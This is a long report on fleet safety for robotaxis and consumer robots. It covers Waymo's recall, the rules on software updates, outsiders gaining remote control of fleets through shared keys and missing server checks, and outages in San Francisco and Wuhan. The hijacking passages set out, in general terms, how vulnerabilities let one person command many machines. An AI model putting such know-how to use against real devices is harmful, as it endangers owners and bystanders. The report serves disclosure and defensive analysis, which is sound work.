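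Waymo's cars sometimes drove at speed into freeway construction zones. Six did so in Phoenix in April. Waymo restricted its freeway driving, made some changes to how it responds to closures, and lifted the restriction. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where work was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on June 8 its Safety Board decided on a recall.

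NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 Waymo vehicles. Waymo's new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight against other hazards and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo began sending the software on June 16, and its first filing with NHTSA is dated a day later. It resumed freeway trips on June 25 and had updated every car capable of driverless operation by June 29. The cars kept carrying passengers on ordinary streets throughout.

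Thirteen days is fast for nearly 4,000 vehicles, and close to the time Waymo took to send its school bus correction to 3,067 cars in November 2025. A network could deliver the files much sooner. Waymo may have staged the release or waited for cars to return to their depots, but the reason for the pace isn't in the filing.

Finding and understanding the fault took longer than sending the repair. More than eleven weeks passed between the first Phoenix incident on April 11 and the last update. During that time Waymo protected people mainly by restricting where its cars could drive, which was a much simpler command.

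A fast repair can be incomplete. The changes after April didn't prevent the incidents in May, and California barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November after more cars entered a construction closure. Software updates make it easy to try another fix, which is good for safety as long as the company keeps the restriction in place until it has good evidence that the fix works.

The filing also shows that Waymo found the fault, decided on the recall, wrote and installed the remedy, and decided when to resume freeway driving. NHTSA received reports of these steps, but Waymo didn't need its approval for the software.

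### Rules for vehicle updates

American carmakers certify their own vehicles and need no permission to send an update. The law requires them to report a safety defect within five working days of deciding that one exists. Rivian decided that a defect existed on November 16, 2023, a day after it sent out the repair.

UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021, requires vehicle makers to have a software update management system, which is a set of documented procedures for testing, recording and protecting updates. An official body inspects the system and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. The regulation covers cars, vans, buses, trucks, trailers and some farm vehicles whose software can be updated. It applies in countries that approve each type of vehicle before sale, and the European Union has required it for all new vehicles since July 2024.

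The maker must work out before each release whether the update affects anything that the authorities approved, and if so it may need a new or extended approval. For remote updates, the regulation requires that:

- the vehicle can return to its previous software, or reach a safe state, if an update fails or stops halfway
- the vehicle has enough power to complete the update
- the maker tells the user about the update beforehand and about the result afterwards
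- nobody can drive the vehicle during an installation that would make driving unsafe

These rules address updates that fail to install. Jeep's update seems to have installed properly and failed later, so the duty to return to the earlier software might not have applied. The duty to assess the update's effects beforehand would have been more relevant. The regulation doesn't require a staged release, but such a requirement would be a sensible addition.

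China has a similar mandatory standard, GB 44496-2024. It has applied to newly approved vehicle types since January 1, 2026, and extends to existing types in January 2028. Like the UN regulation, it requires a management system and sets conditions for safe installation.

China also supervises individual updates more closely. Under rules the industry ministry introduced in 2022, a maker must file an update with the ministry before sending it. If the update changes technical parameters the ministry approved, the maker must first apply to amend the approval. Updates to automated driving at Level 3 or above, where the system does the driving under set conditions, need the ministry's approval. A notice in February 2025 tightened these rules and barred makers from using updates to hide defects or avoid responsibility for them.

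Prior approval of driving software lets a regulator stop a bad update before it reaches anyone, a power American regulators don't have. It also delays good updates. If Waymo had needed approval in June, its cars would have gone longer without the improved software, although the restriction on freeway driving would have removed much of the risk. Approval seems most useful for updates that add new abilities and least useful for urgent repairs, which a maker could send first and justify afterwards.

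These vehicle rules don't automatically cover warehouse humanoids or four-legged robots. *Physical AI* treats the UN regulation as a precedent for robots, and recommends that makers check where an update comes from, test the safety functions it affects, release it in stages and make it reversible where feasible. For now, most of these safeguards depend on makers adopting them or customers requiring them by contract.

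## What happened when outsiders gained control of fleets?

Since 2015, outsiders have repeatedly gained the ability to command other people's cars, robot dogs, vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers. In most public cases, the outsider was a security researcher who took over one or two machines as proof and then told the maker. Known malicious attacks are rarer, and the largest one disabled satellite modems, not robots.

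Researchers rarely had to break encryption. Some makers had put the same secret in every machine. Others had given each customer or machine its own credential, but their servers didn't check which machines each credential covered, so one customer's login worked on every customer's machines.

### Cars

In July 2015 the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee while Andy Greenberg, a reporter for *Wired*, was driving it on a highway near St. Louis. From about ten miles away they operated the wipers and radio, then cut the transmission, and the Jeep slowed to a crawl in traffic. Greenberg had agreed to the test and was unharmed. The car's entertainment unit accepted unauthorized connections over the mobile network. The mobile carrier blocked that route within days, and Chrysler began a recall of 1.4 million vehicles.

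Jason Hughes, who ran a business selling parts from salvaged Teslas, reported a weakness to Tesla in March 2017 that was more serious because it was in the company's fleet server. He could pose as any car in the fleet, access its data and send it commands. Tesla had delivered roughly 200,000 cars by then.

Electrek's *The Big Tesla Hack* describes how Hughes proved it. He emailed Aaron Sigel, Tesla's head of software security, who phoned within minutes. From his home in North Carolina, Hughes asked Sigel for the identification number of the nearest Tesla, which was in California, and then moved it with Summon, a feature that moves an empty car forwards or backwards by a few dozen feet. Tesla fixed the main fault within hours and the related ones within days. It paid Hughes $50,000, several times its usual maximum reward.

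Hughes moved only one car, so nobody tested whether the server would have passed on orders to thousands at once. Still, nothing in the account suggests a further barrier, and Tesla's staff worked overnight to fix the flaw. The main protection was probably that an intruder could have moved the cars only a short distance. The same flaw in a fleet of robotaxis would be far more dangerous. Tesla has since required signed commands from most outside applications, which would make the attack harder to repeat.

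In July 2017, a few months after Hughes's report, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told a meeting of US governors that a fleet-wide hack was one of the company's biggest concerns, and joked about someone sending every Tesla to Rhode Island. He didn't mention that Hughes had shown Tesla a real weakness of that kind. The public learned of the case about three years later.

In February 2026 Lars Moravy, Tesla's vice president of vehicle engineering, told the Senate Commerce Committee that nobody outside a Tesla can reach its driving controls. He testified that "the answer is simply no" to whether anyone had been able to take control of the company's vehicles. Electrek's *Tesla exec tells Congress ‘no one has ever’ taken control* contrasts his testimony with the Hughes case and with a 2016 demonstration in which Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese company Tencent, operated a Model S's brakes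 from 12 miles away. Tesla fixed that weakness within ten days.

Moravy's answer was wrong, though he could have accurately testified that no malicious outsider is known to have taken control of a Tesla. His claim about the driving controls is also hard to reconcile with Tesla's letter to Senator Markey the following month, which describes remote staff who can drive its robotaxis. Customers' cars may work differently, but the letter shows that Tesla can build remote access to the driving controls. Senators had good reason to want the full history because Tesla and other companies were using the hearing to ask Congress for federal rules on self-driving vehicles.

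More recent weaknesses have been in the websites that carmakers build for dealers and staff. In June 2024 Sam Curry and three other researchers found that Kia's dealer website gave dealer access to people who weren't dealers. With that access, the researchers could locate, unlock and start almost any Kia built after 2013, a total of millions of cars. They tested this on rental cars and friends' cars. Kia fixed the fault in August 2024 and found no sign that anyone had misused it.

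That November, Curry and another researcher, Shubham Shah, got past weak login checks on a website for Subaru's staff, which would have let them do much the same to millions of Subarus in the United States, Canada and Japan. They unlocked a friend's car and retrieved a year of location history for the car Curry had bought for his mother. Subaru fixed the fault within a day, but employees with the right login could still look up where customers had been.

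### Unitree's robot dogs and humanoids

Unitree, a Chinese maker of relatively cheap four-legged and humanoid robots, has had three major failures since 2025. It stopped answering the researchers who reported the second, but handled the third much better.

The researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre were tinkering with their own Go1 robot dogs when they found that the manufacturer, Unitree, had installed a remote-access service without telling owners. Outsiders could use it to see where robots were, watch their cameras and control those that still had the factory password. The researchers confirmed this on each other's robots. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* reports that Go1s at MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon could also have been vulnerable at some point, but does not say how many robots were exposed in total.

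Unitree shut the service down. It blamed hackers who had illegally obtained the management key for a third-party cloud service, and added that such services are common in robots. By Unitree's own account, then, a single key gave access to customers' robots around the world.

The public evidence doesn't show that the service was an intentional breach of US national security, although John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China, called it one. Makris told Axios that he couldn't say whether Unitree meant to spy or had just written bad software. Either way, owners didn't know about the service, so they couldn't protect themselves from it.

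On September 20, 2025, Makris and Finisterre disclosed a wider problem affecting Unitree's Go2 and B2 robot dogs and its G1 and H1 humanoids. All stored the same key for setting up a wireless connection, so anyone within Bluetooth range who had the key could take complete control. A compromised robot could then take over others nearby, letting the intrusion spread without further human help. As proof, the researchers published software that only restarts a robot. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) called this the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid that the magazine knew of.

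The number of robots at risk depended on where they were. An attacker would have had trouble reaching a single G1 in a university laboratory, but could have taken over fifty in one warehouse one after another. Makris was especially worried about a Go2 that police in Nottinghamshire, England, were testing. He had tried to warn the force before publishing, but it didn't respond.

The researchers had first contacted Unitree in May, and the company stopped answering in July. On September 29, nine days after publication, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, advised owners in the meantime to turn off Bluetooth and keep the robots on a separate Wi-Fi network. He said that owners would have to hack their own robots to secure them properly, which few customers can do.

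By 2026 each Unitree G1 robot had its own device key, so one robot's key should not have worked on another. But Unitree's cloud service gave a robot's key to any customer who asked, without checking that the customer owned the robot. The researcher Olivier Laflamme reported this in May 2026, along with faults in the robot's own software. By combining these flaws, he could take full control of a nearby G1 EDU, the version sold for research and education, and he spread the attack from one robot to a second in the same room.

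Unitree added the missing ownership check in July, before Laflamme published on August 27. The check blocks his method as he demonstrated it, but faults remained in the robot's software. The day after he published, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) could not confirm that a repaired version existed. On September 1, Unitree released new software that reportedly stops the intrusion, although Laflamme had not checked it himself, according to Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026).

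Laflamme praised the company's security team. Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, reports that the company repaired the cloud service within about two months and paid Laflamme $5,000, while Modern Robotics puts his rewards at $6,700. The company had stopped answering researchers in 2025, so paying one a year later is progress.

No one has independently confirmed that the September 2025 fixes reached every robot, or that the September 2026 software works. It is also unclear whether Laflamme's findings apply to other Unitree models. CVE-2026-1442, the weakness in how Unitree protects its update files, still had no listed fix in August.

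Another team said a flaw in cloud services let it take over any G1 connected to the internet. The claim appears in the abstract for a talk at the 2025 congress of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. An abstract is weak evidence, but the claim fits with what Laflamme later found in Unitree's cloud.

A hijacked humanoid can also hurt somebody. Yicai Global's *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* describes a demonstration in which Qu Shipei of the security firm Darknavy took over a Unitree humanoid in about a minute. The robot stopped responding to its own controller and rushed at the reporter, swinging its fist. The demonstration involved only one robot, so it doesn't show that anyone could take over many at once.

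Ghost Robotics has the same problem as Unitree. Spain's cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, has published three serious flaws in the company's Vision 60 robot dog that could let someone on the robot's own wireless network control it or lock out the real operator. INCIBE lists no fix. Since each robot has its own network, an intruder would have to get near every one to take over a fleet.

### Vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers

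Home robots give the clearest examples of one person gaining access to a whole fleet. Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum cleaner with a PlayStation controller. DJI's servers accepted the token for his vacuum as proof that he owned everyone else's too. Lichtenberg (2026), in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, reports nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. The technology news site TechSpot reports about 6,700 vacuums, and more than 10,000 devices including DJI's portable power stations.

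Azdoufal could see through the vacuums' cameras, listen through their microphones and obtain floor plans of strangers' homes. He told journalists at The Verge and did not exploit the access. DJI gives a slightly different account, saying that its own security review found the fault in late January, before two researchers reported it (DroneDJ, 2026). DJI began sending out patches that installed automatically on February 8, according to *A simple attack method provided access to thousands of DJI Romo robovacs*, a notice from Azerbaijan's government cybersecurity agency.

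DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* reports no evidence that anyone misused customers' data. It attributes the activity DJI saw "primarily" to researchers' testing, so there may have been other activity, which DJI doesn't describe. It also lists three security certifications that the Romo already had. If the Romo had them before February, the certification testers either missed the fault or never examined DJI's servers. Buyers therefore have reason to ask whether a certificate covers the servers as well as the robot.

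Hookii's Chinese-made lawnmowers had a simpler fault. Every mower carried the same credential for the company's server, and the server was poorly protected. Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, started with one mower and found 267 connected robots on that server. They confirmed that they could send commands to any of the robots, but they don't describe moving a stranger's mower. They tried to report the weaknesses to Hookii before publishing, and their paper mentions no repair.

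Makris found a much larger exposed fleet of yard robots made by Yarbo, a company with headquarters in New York State and roots in Shenzhen. The robots all had the same administrator password and a remote-access route that owners could not see or control. TechSpot reports that Makris could view information from about 11,000 machines, roughly 5,000 of them in the United States.

According to TechRadar, Makris demonstrated the danger in May 2026 by steering a mower from Germany towards Sean Hollister, a reporter for The Verge who was lying in its path about 6,000 miles away. According to Malwarebytes' *Yarbo responds to robot flaws that could mow down their owners* (2026), the mower ran over Makris himself, which is unlikely if he was in Germany. Neither account mentions an injury.

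The Yarbo case was worse than the others because an intruder could restart a mower after somebody had pressed its emergency stop, and because if an owner changed the shared password, Yarbo's next software update changed it back. Yarbo first promised repairs. Kenneth Kohlmann, a co-founder, then told The Verge that Yarbo would remove the remote access from every machine and let customers decide whether to reinstall it, according to a repost of the interview on Whatschat. This is the right remedy if Yarbo carries it out.

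Shark's robot vacuums show that a fleet can be vulnerable even when each machine has its own credential. Each vacuum had a separate certificate, as good practice recommends, but Shark gave the certificates such broad permissions that one taken from a single vacuum could command others in the same cloud region. A researcher who uses the name tokay0 tested this on two vacuums he had bought. Watching one region for 24 hours, he saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers, and about 674,000 of those machines sent the kind of reply associated with the faulty feature. According to Modern Robotics, he saw these machines on the network but did not break into them.

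James (2026), in *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*, reported on July 17 that the flaw was still unfixed, although a researcher had told Shark about it in March. James recorded it as fixed on July 20. Publicity probably sped up the repair, but Shark may already have been close to finishing it.

DJI and Shark could protect their customers quickly because the failed check was on their own servers. Yarbo and Unitree faced a slower fix because each company's machines shared a built-in password, and replacing it meant sending new software to every machine.

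### The role of AI tools

AI tools helped in both the DJI and the Hookii cases. Azdoufal used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, to work out how his vacuum communicated with DJI's servers and to write his control app. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used CAI, an AI security tool from Alias Robotics. They gave it only the names of three products: the Hookii mower, a Hypershell powered exoskeleton and a HOBOT window-cleaning robot. With people supervising, it found 38 weaknesses in about seven hours. Some of the weaknesses in the exoskeleton and the window cleaner could physically endanger a user.

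The researchers estimate that experts would have needed about 33 hours for the three robots, which makes the AI tool nearly five times faster. An independent team of people examined the exoskeleton in about five hours, with similar results. These figures support a weaker claim than the researchers' conclusion that AI has removed the need for expertise that used to protect robots, and that the same work once took months. The timings weren't controlled measurements, and Alias Robotics has a commercial interest in the tool.

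AI has probably changed how many people can do this work more than how fast they can do it. Azdoufal reached thousands of strangers' homes without looking for security holes. But finding the DJI fault didn't require AI, since the company says it also found the fault in a routine review.

Makers will have to handle more vulnerability reports from outsiders, and some handle few now. Hypershell told the researchers that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports". IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) includes one author's recollection of a similar study from 2017, in which four of six robot makers replied. Two of them promised fixes but never delivered any.

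Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also chose not to request CVE identifiers, the standard public reference numbers for security flaws. They argue that the CVE system is overloaded and does little to get products repaired. The system is overloaded, but without identifiers owners lose the usual place to check whether their machine is affected. Laflamme's two findings, which have CVE identifiers, have been much easier to follow.

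### Real attacks

In May 2024, strangers took over Ecovacs robot vacuums in several US cities. They shouted racial slurs at a Minnesota family through one vacuum's speaker and used another to chase its owner's dog in Los Angeles. Australia's public broadcaster, the ABC, reported the incidents that October. The intruders seem to have taken over individual vacuums, not the company's whole fleet, and the number of households affected isn't public. Ecovacs blamed passwords that customers had reused from other websites, and promised a security update. Researchers had publicly warned about weak protection on the vacuums' cameras before the attacks.

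On February 24, 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, attackers entered the management system of the satellite company Viasat's KA-SAT network through badly configured remote-access equipment. They used the system to send commands that wiped essential data from tens of thousands of customers' modems across Europe, including thousands in Ukraine. The United States, Britain and the European Union later blamed Russia.

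The attack also cut off remote monitoring and control of about 5,800 wind turbines made by the German company Enercon, which used the network to connect to them. The turbines kept running automatically and producing electricity. The attack had disabled a large part of the modem fleet. Viasat described the modems as repairable, but sent distributors nearly 30,000 replacements because that was faster for many customers.

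A modem is much simpler than a robot, but it receives commands from a central system in much the same way. Viasat's modems carried out the attackers' commands because those commands came through the company's real management system, and robots that accept every command from their fleet server would do the same. The turbines were less affected because they could run without instructions.

### Demonstrations, attacks and missing evidence

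None of the demonstrations in this table led to a reported injury. "Within reach" is the researchers' estimate of how many machines they could have affected, and in every case they took over far fewer.

| Case | Machines within reach | What the outsiders did | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks** | | | |
| Viasat modems, 2022 | Tens of thousands, all disabled | Wiped modems and cut remote access to 5,800 turbines | Reset or replaced modems |
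| Ecovacs vacuums, 2024 | Unknown | Drove vacuums and shouted abuse through them | Promised a security update |
| **Demonstrations** | | | |
| Jeep, 2015 | Up to 1.4 million recalled | Slowed one car on a highway | Network block, then new software |
| Tesla, 2017 | Roughly 200,000 | Moved one car | Within days |
| Kia, 2024 | Millions | Controlled test cars | August 2024 |
| Subaru, 2024 | Millions | Unlocked one car and read another's location history | Within a day |
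| Unitree Go1, 2025 | Unknown | Controlled the researchers' own robots | Service shut down |
| Unitree Go2, B2, G1 and H1, 2025 | Any within Bluetooth range | Restarted a robot | Announced, completion unconfirmed |
| Unitree G1 EDU, 2026 | Any within Bluetooth range | Spread from one robot to a second | Cloud fixed, robot software unconfirmed |
| DJI Romo, 2026 | About 7,000 vacuums | Gained access to cameras and floor plans | February 2026 |
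| Hookii mowers, 2026 | 267 | Confirmed they could send commands | None reported |
| Yarbo mowers, 2026 | About 11,000 | Steered one mower towards a reporter | Promised to remove remote access |
| Shark vacuums, 2026 | Up to about 674,000 in one region | Controlled a second vacuum the researcher owned | July 2026 |

The table is a poor guide to which fleets are safest. Researchers examine machines they can buy, and Unitree's robots attract attention partly because they are affordable. Researchers can't buy a Waymo car and take it apart, so the lack of a public case of an outsider commanding a robotaxi fleet is only weak evidence that it can't happen. A few people also account for much of the list. Makris took part in three of the cases, and Curry and Laflamme in two each.

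Makers also hold most of the evidence about misuse. If an intruder only watched through a vacuum's camera, the owner would probably never know, and the traces would be in the maker's server records. When DJI or Kia reports no sign of misuse, outsiders can do little to check. Companies can also keep a case quiet for years, as Tesla did. The number of known real attacks is therefore a minimum.

Information about repairs is also incomplete. On December 2, 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, opened a database of published flaws in robots, drones and their AI software. Modern Robotics reports that only 127 of the database's 255 robot entries, about half, had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% for AI software. Some of the others may have been fixed quietly, but an owner can't tell which. The group also judged that 81 of the robot flaws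 could seriously affect people's physical safety, though this doesn't mean that anyone has used them to cause harm.

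## What happens when the central system fails or is overloaded?

Whole fleets have also stopped without any intruder. The server that sends orders can fail, and so can the network link that carries them. The staff who answer the machines' requests for help can fall behind, and the software that every machine runs can contain a fault. These failures look much the same to a driver stuck behind a stationary robotaxi, but each needs a different remedy. The staff fell behind in San Francisco in December 2025, while the cars in Wuhan apparently lost contact with the server in March 2026.

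### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. A Waymo car treats a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes it also asks remote staff to confirm that it may cross, then waits for the answer. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a Waymo blog post from the following week.

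Normally, requests from different cars arrive spread out because their causes are unrelated, so about 70 people can serve the whole fleet. In a blackout, hundreds of cars send requests at once for the same reason. The first traffic signals failed around noon, and the cars handled the outages for several hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal, replies slowed, and some cars waited at intersections for them. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m. This timeline comes from Waymo (2026), the company's answer to questions from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service.

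Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help, an average of about two per car. Over 96% of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo cautions that some had ordinary causes, such as congestion. SFCTA (2026), a summary by the county's transportation authority, misreports the number of stops as "over 1500" stalled robotaxis.

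Waymo at first treated the number of stops as confidential. At a city hearing on March 2, it still declined to disclose how long the cars had blocked traffic, so nobody outside the company can tell how many of the 1,593 stops lasted two minutes and how many lasted forty.

### What the city found

The city's transport agency compiled its evidence with the fire, police and emergency departments. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 separate incidents involving self-driving cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Three affected the fire department directly:

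- At about 2:20 p.m., firefighters arriving at the burning substation had to move a Waymo car to make room for other crews.
- An ambulance sent out at 5:14 p.m. met a disabled Waymo car on the way. City staff called Waymo's hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
- During a fire near Grant Avenue, the city told the companies to avoid the area at 5:32 p.m. and again at 5:37. A Waymo car still blocked a fire crew. A dispatcher called Waymo about it at 5:43 and was still on hold at 5:53.

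The surge in requests can't explain the car at the substation, which was in the way more than two hours before the surge began, but it probably explains much of the delay in the other two cases.

City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. The overload therefore delayed both the cars waiting for Waymo's staff and the dispatchers who knew which cars were blocking an emergency crew. At 5:46 p.m. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive about the car near Grant Avenue, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026). In June 2025, it had also taken a text from the mayor to get a response, after five calls to the hotline had failed. Relying on the mayor to text the company is a poor emergency procedure, and it would be worse in an earthquake.

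Stopped Waymo cars also blocked seven public transport vehicles, one of them for 41 minutes. Most of the 42 reports came in between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Suspension prevents new rides, but cars already on the road still have to cross dark intersections to return. Waymo also let trips in progress continue to their destinations, a Waymo manager said at the March hearing, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

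SFMTA notes that emergency calls were about 40% above average that day, that the large majority had nothing to do with self-driving cars, and that the harm done by the cars is hard to separate from the harm done by the blackout. The count of 42 is almost certainly low, however, because city workers were too busy to write everything down. The city recorded at least four incidents in which its crews moved cars themselves, while Waymo knew of two.

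### How a queue gets out of hand

This example uses invented figures because Waymo hasn't published its own. Suppose 50 staff each answer one request a minute, and a blackout raises the number of requests to 80 a minute.

Growth of the queue = 80 − 50 = 30 vehicles a minute

Queue after 20 minutes = 30 × 20 = 600 vehicles

Wait for the newest vehicle = 600 ÷ 50 = 12 minutes

Before the surge, a car might have waited a few seconds. Once requests exceed what the staff can answer, each further minute of the surge adds 36 seconds to the wait. The company could respond at the 20-minute mark in several ways:

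| Response after 20 minutes | New requests a minute | Answers a minute | Time to clear the 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 80 | 50 | Never, while the surge lasts |
| Add 30 staff | 80 | 80 | Never; the queue stays at 600 |
| Add 50 staff | 80 | 100 | 30 minutes |
| Let cars settle three-quarters of the questions themselves | 20 | 50 | 20 minutes |

Reducing the number of questions works better than doubling the staff, and a company can do it faster. Acting early helps even more, because only 150 vehicles would be waiting five minutes into the surge, and the change in the last row would clear them in five minutes.

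A real queue would behave a little differently. A waiting car sends no new requests, so the queue grows more slowly as more of the fleet stops, and it can never be longer than the fleet. But stopped cars also block other cars, which then need help too.

The order in which staff answer requests also matters. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others. Telling a boxed-in car that it may go doesn't help until somebody frees the car in front. Smith suspects that companies in this industry manage such queues badly, which could make delays far longer than a staff shortage alone would. A better system would put a car that is blocking an ambulance first, which in the example would cut its wait from 12 minutes to about one. Staff can do that only if they know which car it is, so the emergency hotline needs its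 own staff, who stay available when requests from cars surge.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo made two main changes to its system. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert so that staff can act sooner. Waymo can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars there more context and reduces the number of requests. A Waymo product director told the March hearing that cars in a marked region don't need to contact remote staff about dark lights at all (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). With this remedy, listed in the last row of the table, no person double-checks before a car crosses, which seems acceptable given how many dark signals the cars crossed safely in December.

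The company also reported more training for hotline staff and a system for ranking problems by urgency. It would not say when it would have more capacity to respond, or how many remote staff it has per car.

In January Waymo told the Commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that the rules then being written needed to address. In March one of its managers called its delay in communicating with the city "unacceptable", which is an easier position to defend. Philip Koopman and Missy Cummings, an engineer who once advised the US road safety regulator, both want extra permit conditions once a fleet passes a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Cummings also wants companies to have backup remote staff. San Francisco asked for emergency plans that grow with the fleet and for joint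 exercises to test them. A simple version of these requirements would make a company show how long its cars would wait if a quarter of them requested help within ten minutes.

Better handling of blackouts doesn't prepare a fleet for every emergency. On November 18, 2026, a storm flooded streets in San Francisco, and several Waymo cars that could not get through caused traffic jams. Waymo then paused service in the city (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*), as well as on the Peninsula and in the South Bay (Focal News, 2026, *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets*). The wide pause was probably right, but it would have helped more before the cars reached the water.

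### The Wuhan outage

Police in Wuhan began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. on March 31, 2026, that Apollo Go cars were blocking roads (Caixin Global). Early the next morning, they reported no injuries and said the cause was a suspected system failure, still under investigation. A traffic officer said in a video that at least 100 cars were affected (Reuters, in The Express Tribune, 2026). 凤凰网 later estimated 80 to 100.

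Some cars stopped on elevated roads, where passengers had nowhere safe to go. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that Lu Guanggu, a passenger in one of these cars, spent nearly two hours on a 20-minute journey. Lu could open the doors but stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. Customer service didn't answer, and after about half an hour a recorded voice in the car blamed a "network issue". Videos showed other drivers running into the back of stopped cars.

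The emergency buttons worked for some passengers and failed for others. One passenger reached an agent within seconds and got out of the car. Another pressed the button several times and was cut off each time, then needed more than 20 calls to reach the hotline (凤凰网).

By September 5 Baidu had published neither the cause of the stoppage nor the details of its repairs, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026), and it had not answered a Chinese news outlet's questions about them. Wuhan's transport bureau had promised in April to publish the findings of its investigation. The fullest account of the cause is in the July report by 凤凰网, which traces the stoppage to a break in communication between the cars and Baidu's cloud platform. The break triggered the cars' minimal risk strategy, and they stopped where they were. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, had suspected much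 the same in April.

That account fits what passengers heard, but it doesn't show whether the server crashed or the connection to it broke. Baidu would need to know which, because a second server wouldn't help if the network were down. In either case, passengers would have been safer if the cars could have pulled over without help. Industry analysts quoted in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) suggested that the cars' "safe stop" may not have allowed for many cars using it at once.

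When Apollo Go resumed service in August, it operated only in outlying districts, away from the busiest roads. Users in one district got rides easily, while those in another waited a long time without finding a car.

### China's pause on new permits

The outage also affected Baidu's competitors. In April the industry ministry and two other agencies met officials from cities with robotaxis and told local governments to review their own programmes. China then stopped issuing new licences for level 4 vehicles, which drive without a human standing by. *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Star, relies on unnamed people for this account. Companies could not add robotaxis, start pilot projects or enter new cities, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage*. Reuters could not immediately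 verify the pause, and the ministries did not respond to its questions.

The national review ended in late June, and some cities had begun issuing permits again by late July, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). That report also relies on unnamed sources, but later public announcements support it. The carmaker Xpeng received a licence to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou in October, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026). Monika's *Pony.ai secures autonomous vehicle testing permits in Changsha* (2026) reported on December 1 that Pony.ai, one of Baidu's main rivals, had received new road-testing permits. The pause therefore lasted about three months and seems to be over, though cities may be reopening at different speeds.

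A longer-lasting result may be a mandatory national safety standard, which the industry ministry released on August 4 and which takes effect on July 1, 2027 (People's Daily Online, *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems*, 2026). It covers passenger and cargo vehicles at level 4 and at level 3, where a person must be ready to take over (Chi, *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*, 2026). The draft completed in June requires a vehicle to handle an unstable connection or a failure of remote assistance with its own systems, without relying on remote staff. If the final text keeps that rule, a car that stops in the middle of an elevated road whenever it loses its connection to the server would probably break it.

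The rule seems better targeted than the pause on permits, which limits how many cars the next outage can affect but does nothing about the cars already on the road.

### Drone boats off California

The US Navy had a much clearer case of link failure in August 2025, when Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, went down worldwide during a test of uncrewed boats off the California coast. Two dozen boats drifted for almost an hour while their operators could not reach them. Reuters learned of this from internal Navy documents, and Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon's Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026) carries the full report.

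The link had already struggled in April 2025, during tests that combined boats and flying drones. Controlling several machines at once used so much data that Starlink could not provide a solid connection. In a safety report, the Navy wrote that "Starlink reliance exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load". It also faulted radios and a network system from two other suppliers.

A link can therefore be overloaded just as a control room can, and a test with one boat won't reveal it. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the benefits of a cheap service available everywhere outweigh the risk of an outage. That may justify buying the service, but the boats should still be able to do something useful when it stops. The Navy lost some testing time during the hour adrift, but in a war two dozen drifting boats would be easy targets.

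### Four kinds of failure

The cases differ in what was still working:

| What failed | Case | What still worked | Most useful remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | Possibly Wuhan, 2026 | The cars' doors, and presumably their own driving software | A second server, and cars that can park without one |
| Link | Navy boats, 2025; possibly Wuhan | The boats and their operators | A second network from a different provider |
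| Human staff | San Francisco, 2025 | The driving software and, as far as is known, the server and link | Fewer questions, reserve staff and a separate emergency line |
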